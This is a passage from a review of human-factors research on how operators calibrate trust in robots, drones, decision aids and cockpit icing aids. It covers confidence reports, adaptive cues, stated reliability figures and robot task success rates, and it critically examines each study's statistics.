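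This matters more than the reduction in failures because it shows where the reduction came from. If every report had been accurate, a participant who checked the reports against what she saw would have behaved much like one who simply obeyed them. Random reports make it possible to tell these participants apart. If a participant obeys random reports too, the quality of her decisions depends on that of the reports, and an inaccurate report can make the team do worse than it would with no report, as in the earlier example of an operator who took over at random.

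Random reports are also the better test of whether a report causes people to change modes, because a random "very bad" is as likely on an easy map as on a difficult one. An informed "very bad" tends to come with a difficult map, so a participant might take over because she has just seen debris rather than because of the report.

However, Conlon and colleagues pooled the random reports with the informed ones instead of analysing them separately, so people could have ignored the random reports while the informed ones produced the whole pattern. The printed statistics make this unlikely. The *F*-value, which compares the differences between labels with the scatter within each label, appears to be 29 for informed reports alone and 53 for both kinds together. If people had ignored the random reports, adding the tasks with those reports would have reduced the differences between labels and lowered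 the *F*-value.

Participants had little chance to discover that the reports were random. Each saw about four of them, after training with a robot that drove well. A robot whose reports are accurate will also sometimes fail after reporting "good" confidence, so one or two unexpected outcomes would not have been enough to reveal that the reports were random. The result shows that people act on reports they have no particular reason to doubt, but not that they would keep doing so over a long mission. The paper also excludes the random reports from its test of failures, so it gives no estimate of the harm they did.

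Participants also did not always follow the reports. They still used automatic control on some tasks with "bad" or "very bad" reports, which Conlon and colleagues suggest may reflect a bias towards automation. But each manual move reduced the bonus, so it made sense to let even a robot with a poor report cross open ground.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), published the same year, reports better performance, informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust. It should not count as a replication, because Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers as publications from a single study of 155 people. The claim of increased trust should also be read alongside the non-significant ratings in the other paper.

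In all of these tasks, the robot gave its report before it moved, and the hazards then stayed where they were. The study therefore does not show how people respond to an outdated report, the problem that Conlon and colleagues later addressed with their surprise check. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study by Conlon, in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot that updated its reports as it explored, but gives no results.

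### Confidence in advice about casualties

A robot can also report its confidence in its advice, leaving the operator to decide whether to follow it. Researchers tested this with 66 people in a simulated search of a collapsed hotel on the online game platform Roblox. Participants told a robot where to search, and a trained experimenter secretly controlled it. When the robot found a survivor, it assessed the injuries and recommended medical supplies. Participants then chose one of three supplies and learned whether the rescue had succeeded.

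The robot gave its advice as graphics, text or both, depending on the group. Each participant did two 20-minute missions, one with the robot's confidence displayed as bars, percentages or both, and one without the confidence display. The advice was right 70% of the time and wrong about the same survivors for every participant.

The analysis covered only the first mission, which left six groups of 9 to 13 people. It tested whether the link between people's trust in the robot and their compliance, meaning how often they took its advice, depended on how humanlike they found it. In two of the three groups that saw no confidence figures, trust and compliance rose together more strongly among people who found the robot humanlike. None of the three groups that saw confidence figures showed this pattern. This may be because people without a confidence figure relied on their general impression of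 the robot.

This is weak evidence. The researchers ran 18 such tests and accepted results at the 10% level, so they could expect about two positive results by chance, and they found five. Their measure of compliance also counted following bad advice the same as following good advice, so someone who always complied would have scored 100% while being wrong about three survivors in ten. To find out whether the confidence figures helped, they would have to compare how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, with and without the figures.

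### A cue that appears when the operator relies too much

The feedback in these experiments did not depend on what the operator was doing. A system could instead monitor the operator's choices and interrupt only when the operator seems to be relying on it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested such a method in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, using a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or look at the road image and decide for themselves.

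The method compares three probabilities:

- *P*ₐᵤₜₒ, the chance that the automatic inspection is right;
- *P*ₘₐₙ, the chance that the participant's own inspection is right;
- *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ, the participant's estimate of *P*ₐᵤₜₒ.

The software cannot observe *P*ₜᵣᵤₛₜ, so when she chooses automatic inspection, it assumes that she expects the drone to do better than she would. If *P*ₘₐₙ is higher than *P*ₐᵤₜₒ, the software marks that choice as overtrust, and it shows a cue if she also made such a choice at either of the previous two checkpoints. Choosing manual inspection when the drone would do better counts as undertrust in the same way.

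The weather was good for the first six checkpoints, and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. Okamura and Yamada had told participants that people averaged 75% on manual inspections. In the storm, participants were right 85 to 90% of the time when they inspected manually, so they should have switched to manual inspection if accuracy was all that mattered.

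One group got no cue. The others got one of four cues as soon as they pressed the "Auto" button: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." Everyone could also see a continuous indicator of the drone's reliability, which dropped when the storm began. The table compares the first six checkpoints with the tenth to fifteenth.

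| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct reports, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people barely changed their behaviour, even though they could see the indicator drop, hear the thunder and see the picture darken. All four groups with cues manually inspected significantly more checkpoints in the storm than before it. Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue, and it was also the only cue that significantly improved people's ability to tell damaged road from undamaged road. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct reports, but that share was based on only six inspections per person.

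Okamura and Yamada think the written message may have worked best because it was the only cue that referred to the participant's choice. They recommend noticeable cues that point to the next possible action. People who saw the message still left more than a third of the inspections to a drone that was no better than chance. They gained less than half the accuracy they could have gained by inspecting everything themselves.

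The final sample was also less random than the original assignment, because the analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants. These people did not get through 15 checkpoints in time, mostly because they had flown the drone off course. That left between 18 and 29 people in each group.

Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, report that a simple adaptive cue helped with both overtrust and undertrust in a further drone experiment with 70 people. If an operator took the joystick after an early failure, a cue for undertrust could prompt them to try the robot again.

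### Cue or continuous display

Okamura and Yamada conclude that adaptive cues worked where continuous information did not, but the groups with cues also had the continuous indicator. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of adding a cue to a display, not of replacing the display with a cue. The written message might have been less convincing without the indicator, which participants could check to see why their choice might be a bad idea. Because every group had the indicator, its own effect is unknown.

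Participants responded only weakly to the indicator, whereas operators in the slalom and health-bar experiments changed modes more appropriately when they had a continuous display. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants noticed the drop but did not have time to learn what it meant for the drone's performance. Participants also got no feedback on whether an inspection was correct.

Time pressure may also have led some people to stay with the automatic inspection. The goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. Okamura and Yamada expected each automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, each manual one 15 seconds and each flight between checkpoints 10 seconds. By those figures, someone who inspected the first six checkpoints automatically and the other 16 manually would need about 510 to 520 seconds. The software would have counted staying with the automatic inspection as overtrust,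 even if the person was trying to finish on time.

The detection method is equivalent to the takeover rule with the burden *k* set to zero. Okamura and Yamada propose correcting this by multiplying *P*ₘₐₙ by a factor for how willing the operator is to do the task herself. Suppose her chance of success is 75%, the robot's is 60%, and she is also searching for casualties. With a factor of 0.7, the software compares 52.5% with 60% and does not interrupt her. The designer would have to estimate the factor for each kind of work, and the factor could change as soon as she spotted a casualty.

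A real system would also have to estimate *P*ₐᵤₜₒ and *P*ₘₐₙ, which the simulation fixed or assumed in advance. *P*ₘₐₙ is harder to estimate because it differs between operators. If the software used an average from experts, it would prompt the novices in the tunnel experiment to intervene more, although their help did not reliably improve the robot's exploration.

People might follow such a cue even when it is wrong. The message about a bad choice is more like an instruction than a confidence report is, and Okamura and Yamada displayed the message only when switching to manual would have improved accuracy. We therefore cannot tell from their results which participants reconsidered the drone's reliability and which did as they were told. A group that saw the cues at random times, like the random reports in the grid world, would have helped to separate the two.

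*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method called Pred-RC, which predicts how likely the user is to rely on the system with and without a cue. It shows the cue if that would encourage the user to rely on a system that will probably succeed. This reduced the number of cues while still avoiding too much or too little reliance.

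Warmsley and colleagues also tested whether better self-assessment helps when the system's accuracy stays the same. Participants worked with two image classifiers. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time and asked for help when their confidence was low. One measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The other used a neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first of two rounds, each with eight people, participants reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with the trained self-assessment. Across the study, the trained self-assessment improved team performance by about 5%.

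These participants could learn how good the self-assessment was because they worked through 50 images with each classifier and saw its label and confidence after every decision. In the grid world, people saw about four reports each, so they had little basis for judging them. The small study of classifiers suggests that operators can come to value a more accurate report, but they may need dozens of examples first.

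## Experiments comparing stated reliability with reliability learned by use

A manufacturer could try to spare operators a long learning period by stating the system's success rate at the start. Most research on whether this works has used decision aids, programs that recommend an answer and leave the choice to a person. An aid can give many recommendations in an hour, so researchers can control how many errors people see.

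### What experience leaves out

An operator who is told that a robot fails on 5% of segments has information that she might not get from using it for 20 segments. The robot has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing all 20 without a failure, and an operator who had not been told the rate might then conclude that it never fails. If the robot fails on 1% of segments, the chance of seeing no failure is 82% over 20 segments and 37% over 100.

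Some failures also stay hidden from the operator. Suppose a robot searches rooms and marks each one "occupied" or "empty". The operator sends rescuers to the occupied rooms, so she soon learns how often that mark is right. Nobody checks the rooms marked empty, so she never learns how often the robot misses a casualty, which is the more dangerous error.

People also weigh odds differently depending on how they learned them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between a certain win of 3 and an 80% chance of winning 4. Among people who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of a group that had to discover the odds by pressing buttons to sample the outcomes. People who read about a rare outcome, here the one-in-five chance of winning nothing, tend to give it too much weight,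 while people who learn about it by sampling tend to give it too little.

Small samples explain part of the difference. The typical participant drew about 15 outcomes from the two options together. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 58% chance of seeing the zero no more than once, which is below its true rate. An operator of a mostly reliable robot is in a similar position, although she may also have read its success rate.

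*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models how people learn to rely on an automated assistant while searching for objects in a drone interface. In this type of model, people form expectations from remembered cases, and recent or similar cases count most. A stated percentage is not a remembered case, which may be one reason people don't treat it like experience.

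People also remember the consequences of a failure. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise images they had seen before, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and the outcome of the trial also influenced the ratings. An operator might lose more trust if a robot's wrong turn ends in a collision than if she catches the same mistake in time, though both are equally good evidence about the robot's navigation.

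### Trust after visible errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. Students with little experience of the aid thought it trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

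A likely reason is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so each error surprises them. A stated reliability of 90% could reduce the surprise by warning them to expect one error in ten. Lewis and colleagues cite studies in which faults did not necessarily lower trust if people knew about them beforehand, and suggest that predictability may matter as much as reliability.

Dzindolet and colleagues told some students why the aid might err, rather than how often. For example, it could mistake a shadow with a human outline for a soldier. These students trusted the aid more. They also relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

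A student who knows that shadows can cause false reports may therefore excuse every error, even if the aid makes too many. The explanation would be more useful if it helped her decide which recommendations to reject. She could check the photograph for a misleading shadow whenever the aid reported a soldier, but only if she could see what had triggered the report.

The students looking at photographs also risked little by using the aid again. Lewis and colleagues report that when the risk is high, people who have lost trust in automation take longer to start using it again. A rescue operator might therefore need more than an explanation to resume using automation after a serious failure.

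### Disclosing the reliability of a combat-identification aid

Canadian researchers compared disclosed and undisclosed reliability using an aid meant to prevent soldiers from shooting at their own side. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the project. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the result is "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. The soldier has to judge how much that result means.

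Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, had 24 people perform a simulated combat identification task with and without an automated aid. The aid's "unknown" response correctly indicated an enemy 67% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. The researchers told half of the participants these figures and left the other half to work them out by using the aid.

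Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure of reliance, because a participant with sharp eyes could score well while ignoring the aid. The researchers used signal detection theory to separate two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how readily the person shoots when the evidence is unclear. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the best response bias after an "unknown" is

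β = *P*(friend | unknown) / *P*(enemy | unknown)

| "Unknown" means an enemy | Best β | Best β if shooting a friend is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | 4 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1 |

A β of 0.25 means that a participant should shoot unless the figure looks more than four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. The participant's actual β comes from the hit rate *H*, the share of enemies shot, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of friends shot:

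β = exp[(*z*(*F*)² − *z*(*H*)²)/2]

The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who shoots 90% of the enemies and 20% of the friends has a β of 0.63. That is slightly too cautious if "unknown" is correct 67% of the time and much too cautious if it is correct 80% of the time. Someone who kept the same β in both conditions would not be adjusting to the aid's reliability.

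Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who had only their experience of using it. Bryant reports that people had difficulty estimating its reliability themselves.

Participants who thought the aid more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief about its reliability did not correlate with reliance, and Bryant takes this as a sign that trust mediates between the two. The sample is too small to settle this, because with 24 people and one pair of values from each, even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4 in either direction.

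A laboratory can choose its own penalties, but in combat, killing a friend is usually much worse than letting an enemy escape for a moment. The last column of the table shows that if it is four times as bad, a soldier should be cautious after an "unknown" that is right 67% of the time and neutral after one that is right 80% of the time. Soldiers who learned in training to shoot more readily after "unknown" might therefore carry the wrong habit into the field.

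The simulated aid also differed from the prototypes of real systems in how people activated it and how it gave its answers. In a second experiment, these differences changed trust but generally not reliance. In another study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve soldiers wore goggles of varying darkness and fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. The conditions were more realistic, but the study tested the effect of the aid's reliability, not the effect of disclosing it.

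### Displaying the figure with the aid's answer

A soldier may forget a reliability figure given in a briefing, and the figure may go out of date. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, therefore tested four displays that showed the aid's reliability alongside its answer. The displays showed reliability as either a pie chart or a mesh that became patchier as reliability fell, and they either combined it with the target's identity in one symbol or showed the two separately. Participants used the displays in a simulated battle in one experiment and saw brief still scenes from the simulation in another.

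People relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and how reliable that identification was. Bryant's account of the project's display experiment reports the same advantage, and also reports higher sensitivity when the reliability graphic degraded visibly. One explanation is that people under time pressure look only at the target's identity if they can. With a combined symbol, they cannot read the identity without also seeing its reliability.

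The combined symbol improved how far people shifted towards the aid's answer, while the degrading graphic was associated with a different skill, telling friends from enemies more accurately. A designer who wanted to correct overreliance would therefore have more reason to combine the symbols than to replace a pie chart with a mesh. These displays also allow the stated figure to change during a mission, and other researchers took this further by giving pilots updated confidence.

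### Stated figures that are too high or too low

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, studied what happens when the stated reliability is wrong. They gave people automation that was 75% reliable while they worked on two tasks at once. They told one group that it was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four.

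At first, people expected the reliability they had heard about. The group that expected 90% overestimated the automation's reliability, but after the first day its estimates no longer differed from the true rate. The group that expected 60% still underestimated the reliability at the end of both experiments.

A person who simply added new observations to the stated figure would correct both errors equally fast. Suppose people treat the stated figure as the result of 20 earlier attempts, and then see 45 successes and 15 failures. The middle column below gives their estimates if they count every attempt equally, and the last column gives their estimates if they count each failure one and a half times as much as a success.

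| Stated reliability | Estimate, all attempts count equally | Estimate, failures count more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 69% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |

The true rate is 75%. If people give failures more weight than successes, the group that started too high ends up close to the true rate, while the group that started too low stays ten points below it. These numbers are illustrative, but this weighting could explain the asymmetry. The image-recognition experiment also found that people gave failures extra weight. People who expected a poor system may also have noticed its errors more readily because the errors confirmed what they had heard.

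The groups showed few differences in how they used the automation. As people gained experience, they generally used it as much as before or more, whatever reliability figure they had heard. A manufacturer that cautiously understates a robot's reliability may therefore give operators a lasting poor opinion of the robot without making them supervise it more closely. The stated figure could have a larger effect on a first mission, because operators would have little experience to weigh against it.

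### Choosing which probability to state

A correct figure can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Detectors with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors, as with the two voice alarms that were both "correct 60% of the time". Suppose three detectors each examine 1,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a threat, and each makes 50 errors.

| Detector | Threats missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Alarms that are true | Silences that are right |
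|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 50 | 95% | 67% | 100% |
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 95% | 75% | 97% |
| Reluctant | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 95% |

An operator who took the overall figure literally would expect 95% of alarms to be true, but a third of the cautious detector's alarms are false. She would also check for problems when that detector was silent, which is never necessary. With the reluctant detector, she could act on every alarm immediately.

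Du and colleagues' participants did worst when they knew only a detector's hit and correct-rejection rates, which are hard to use. For example, the cautious detector catches 100% of threats and stays silent for 94% of safe photographs. Working out from those figures that 67% of its alarms are correct requires base-rate arithmetic that few people can do while steering with a joystick.

More surprisingly, people did about as well with the overall success rate as with the separate chances that an alarm or a silence was right. The overall rate is the same kind of figure, the chance that a judgement is correct, but averaged over alarms and silences. In the table, the overall 95% is within five points of the right figure for silences, which make up at least 85% of each detector's judgements. An overall rate could do more harm where the operator responds mainly to alarms and most of them are false.

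### Success rates of general-purpose robots

Unlike a factory robot, which repeats tested tasks, a household robot may get requests that nobody has tried, so its owner has to infer its reliability from other tasks. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how non-experts do this. Robot foundation models are general-purpose models that turn an instruction and camera images into movements. Researchers usually report a model's task success rate, which is the share of attempts in which it completes a task.

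Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant judged 16 tasks that robot arms had performed in published evaluations, such as closing an oven door or moving a banana to a sink. Before each task, the participant saw some, all or none of four kinds of information. The participant then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, with successes shown in proportion to the robot's real success rate.

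| Information | Example | Participants who called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate for this task | "1/5 times, or 20%" | 79% |
| Likely way of failing at this task | Picks up the wrong object | 63% |
| Past success rate on a similar task | "4/5 times, or 80%" | 84% |
| Past failure on a similar task | Grasps the can, then halts | 71% |

Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot doing the task in their home. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, but made them more likely to feel they had enough information. That seems reasonable, because a person who knows the robot may drop a pan lid can prepare for it without liking the robot any better.

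Only the estimated success rate for the requested task significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do. With that estimate, they predicted 61.9% of outcomes correctly. Yet the 16 success rates average 66%, so someone who always predicted success could expect to do slightly better. Someone who knew every rate and predicted success only when it was above 50% could expect to be right 76% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

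People were also more confident than the robot's estimated success rates justified. When they strongly agreed that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, which Sheidlower and colleagues see as a possible sign of miscalibration. A person who relaxes at that level of confidence would see the robot fail in about one of every four attempts.

The robot's success rate on a similar task was a poor guide to its success rate on the task in question in this set of tasks, although most participants called this information useful. Three members of the research group chose the most similar task for each of the 16 by comparing the skills required. On average, the success rates of a task and its match differ by 30 percentage points. For example, the robot put a can of soup in the refrigerator 80% of the time but managed the matching task with a bottle of tea only 20%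 of the time. A participant who ignored the matches and guessed 66% for every task would have been off by only 19 points on average.

Nine of the 16 matches paired tasks from different models, and one robot's record may not predict another's well. But even the seven pairs from the same model differed by an average of 27 points. Nineteen participants mentioned that the usefulness of past data depended on how similar the tasks were, and one said they would disregard data from a task that was not similar enough.

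Eleven of the 16 success rates came from only five attempts each, and none came from more than 12. If a robot succeeds in four of five attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 28% to 99%. The interface displayed the count along with the percentage, but the percentage itself looks equally precise whether it comes from five attempts or 500.

The figures presented as the robot's estimates were these measured rates. They were accurate within the study because the same rates determined which videos people saw. A deployed robot would have to calculate an estimate for a new task, and that calculation could be wrong. Participants were divided on whether to believe such estimates, with 30 preferring them and 31 preferring real data.

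When asked what else would help, 38 participants wanted more of the same kinds of information. Others asked how fast the robot worked, how badly it could fail, whether it could recover and how it performed in different surroundings. Thirteen wanted the robot's actual record on the requested task, and eight wanted to watch it try repeatedly.

Fourteen people in a university lobby answered similar questions while watching a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. They too found all four kinds of information useful. Some worried about damage, and one imagined a can falling on a ceramic tile floor. In a success rate, that fall and a harmless pause both count as one failure, although the owner would want to supervise the robot much more closely when a failure could cause damage.

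### How long a stated figure remains useful

A stated reliability figure is most useful before the operator has much experience with the robot. If the manufacturer has tested the robot 100 times in corridors like hers, she needs about 100 attempts to estimate its success rate equally well. If the figure comes from only five tests, she needs about five.

If the manufacturer tested the robot in easier conditions than the operator's, she needs fewer attempts before her own estimate of its reliability is as accurate as the stated figure. Suppose the robot completed 90% of segments in the manufacturer's corridors but completes only 60% in the damaged building. After 20 attempts, her estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so it will probably be much closer to the true rate than the stated 90% is. Before relying on a stated figure, she needs to know how many attempts it is based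 on and where they took place.

Telling operators how reliable an aid is can also help when its reliability changes in ways they can't see. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the aid's reliability differed between conditions, but an "unknown" from the aid looked the same at 67% reliability as at 80%. Telling people the reliability helped them respond to a difference they had trouble detecting. Barg-Walkow and Rogers kept reliability constant for days, and what people were told about it at the start made little difference to how they used the automation. The two experiments also differed in their tasks and measures, but together they suggest that stating a figure helps most when it alerts people to a change.

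The operator still can't tell from a single average in which corridors she should drive the robot herself, but a manufacturer could state separate success rates for clear and dusty corridors. The robot would not have to calculate its confidence, but the operator would have to recognise the dust in time, and the manufacturer would have to test the robot in dusty conditions.

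## Simulator experiments with pilots and drivers shown the system's current confidence

Separate success rates for different conditions help an operator only if she can tell which condition she is in, and a pilot in icy cloud often can't. Some ice builds up on surfaces she cannot see from the cockpit, such as the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), and changes in the aircraft's handling are hard to feel. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. But a pilot has to suspect ice before she looks for it, and the worst encounters these pilots described began suddenly.

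Bragg and colleagues were developing an aid that would use the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. A neural network would estimate from sensor readings how far ice had degraded the aircraft's performance and control, and a cockpit display would show the pilot this estimate.

The diagnosis matters because ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane require nearly opposite responses. If the wing stalls (loses lift), the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. The wrong response can make the stall worse.

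### Wrong advice about ice

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested such an aid with 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. Nine pilots flew without the aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

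Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without the aid when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm on the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

In one example from Bragg and colleagues, pilots stalled on 30% of approaches without the aid, on 18% when the aid was right and on 89% when it was wrong. If those rates applied to every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to more stalls than having no aid. The table shows this and what pilots could gain from knowing when to ignore the aid.

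| What the pilot has | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| The aid, with no sign of when it is wrong | 39% |
| The aid, and a report that flags 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice | 26% |
| The aid, and a report that flags all the wrong advice and nothing else | 22% |

The figures in the last two rows are only illustrative, since they assume that a pilot who sees a flag ignores the aid and does as well as a pilot who never had one. The chart does not separate the two displays. The 89% may come from a small number of approaches, since eight in nine rounds to 89%. The 70% also includes the approaches without ice.

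The same rates give the accuracy that the aid would need before it became worth having. If *p* is the chance that it is right, the pilot breaks even when

18*p* + 89(1 − *p*) = 30

which gives a *p* of about 83%. A well-calibrated confidence report of 75% may sound encouraging, but in this example the pilot should ignore the aid whenever she sees it. Wrong advice is so much worse than no advice that the aid has to be right five times out of six to make up for it.

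### A running display of the aid's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would make good use of a display of a system's current confidence. They assigned 30 instructor pilots to two groups of 15, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. One group learned only how reliable the aid was overall. The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence and how it had changed over time.

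Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which may explain some of the reduction, because wing and tailplane ice need very different responses. A pilot who starts the tailplane recovery on the aid's advice and then sees the aid's confidence fall has a reason to try the other recovery, while a pilot who knows only the overall rate has to decide from the feel of the aircraft.

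The group with the updated display also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the other group had been told the aid's overall reliability. Those pilots may have revised the figure they were told after seeing the aid make mistakes, as people did in the experiments on stated reliability.

Pilots in both groups had the aid, so the experiment shows that updated confidence is better than an overall figure, but not that the aid with updated confidence is better than no aid. That comparison matters because an aid with no indication of when it was wrong could have made the pilots perform worse, as it did in the earlier experiment. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, also criticises earlier studies of confidence displays for lacking a suitable control group.

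### Confidence attached to a command or a diagnosis

With a command display, the pilot doesn't have to work out the right action from a diagnosis. When the aircraft is about to stall, that may be worth the risk of a wrong command. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, recommend command displays for such emergencies, but status displays when a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot has more time. The 2001 paper concluded more cautiously that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

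When an aid reports its confidence, a pilot can check its diagnosis more easily from a status display than from a command display. Suppose the aid is 60% sure that the ice is on the tailplane. If the status display reads "tailplane ice, 60%", the pilot knows there is a 40% chance of something else and can look for evidence. Shaking in the controls suggests tailplane ice, while shaking in the airframe suggests wing ice. If a command display reads "pull back, 60%", she knows to doubt the command, but she has to work out which diagnosis led to it before she can check it, and she may not have time.

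A designer could therefore show commands only when the aid's confidence is above the break-even point, and otherwise show the diagnosis with its confidence. But the display would then change form just as the situation became harder to interpret, and pilots would need to practise with both forms.

### Confidence shown for each decision

In cockpit experiments, a pilot can watch the aircraft respond and change her mind. Other experiments have given people a confidence figure for a single choice, which makes it easier to calculate how well they used the figure.

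Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for a hidden enemy target in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second. An aid then showed its confidence that a target was present, as a number and a coloured bar. Participants answered yes or no and were told whether they were right. The aid's confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%, and it was calibrated: at each level, exactly that percentage of the images contained a target. Other trials had no aid.

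Participants said "target" more often when the aid was more confident, and they also gave more false alarms. With clear images, they reported a target in 26% of the empty images when the aid's confidence was 25%, 40% when it was 50%, and 63% when it was 75%. Spain and Bliss describe these false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence and compare them to automation bias, the habit of following an automated cue instead of weighing the evidence.

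However, good decisions would also produce more false alarms here. If a target is present three times in four and the image is hard to read, the best answer is nearly always "target", which makes most of the empty images false alarms. The published averages show that participants followed the reports too little. At 75% confidence, they said "target" on 18.4 of 24 clear images, including 3.8 of the six empty ones. They therefore found 14.6 of the 18 targets and were right on about 17 images, or 70%. The table shows the same calculation for the other conditions.

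| Aid's confidence that a target is present | Correct, clear images | Correct, distorted images | Correct if they had only followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 64% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% | 51% | 50% |
| 25% | 70% | 53% | 75% |

A report of 50% gives no information about whether a target is present, so the middle row shows how well participants did by eye. The confidence reports helped them, but they would have done better by answering "target" at every 75% and "no target" at every 25%. The clear images were so hard to read that even perfectly combining what they saw with the report would barely have exceeded 75% accuracy. Participants could see almost nothing useful in the distorted images, but they still overruled the aid.

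Participants fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have achieved by simply following the aid when it reported 25% on a distorted image. They were right on 53% of those images, but following the aid would have made them right on 75%. A report of 25% was as informative as one of 75%, since it meant a 75% chance that there was no target. But participants could also take 25% to mean that the aid was unreliable at that moment, and anyone who did would rely on their own judgment of the image instead. Wording the report as "Probably no target (75%)" would have given the same information with less risk of this mistake.

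In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) gave 115 people the same kind of task and found that their trust was inappropriate when the aid's confidence was low. Spain suggests that they judged the aid's reports by analogy, using surface cues, instead of working out what the figures meant.

One such cue was the aid's reputation. Spain and Bliss told some participants that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete, although its reports were equally accurate. When the image was distorted and the aid was 75% confident, participants who thought it was advanced reported a target on an average of 20.3 of 24 images, compared with 17.8 for those who thought it was obsolete. At 50% confidence, the figures were 15.7 and 12.8. The label made no significant difference on clear images. A manufacturer's claims may therefore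 influence operators most when they can't see well themselves, for example in a dusty corridor.

### Where a confidence figure did not help

Price found no benefit from confidence displays in a more complicated decision. Participants chose between American prescription drug insurance plans, which differed in several features, with help from a program that recommended one. Depending on the condition, they saw no confidence display or saw the program's confidence in a form such as a number, bar, pie chart, colour, word or face. The form of the display did not affect trust, whether measured by ratings or behaviour. Trust and performance also did not differ between people who saw a display and those who did not.

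Comparing insurance plans already takes up working memory. Price points out that if a task is limited by attention, more information will not improve performance, because the person has no attention left to use it. Participants also learned after every trial how they had done, so people without a display could have judged the program's reliability from experience. People with a display may have done the same and ignored the display.

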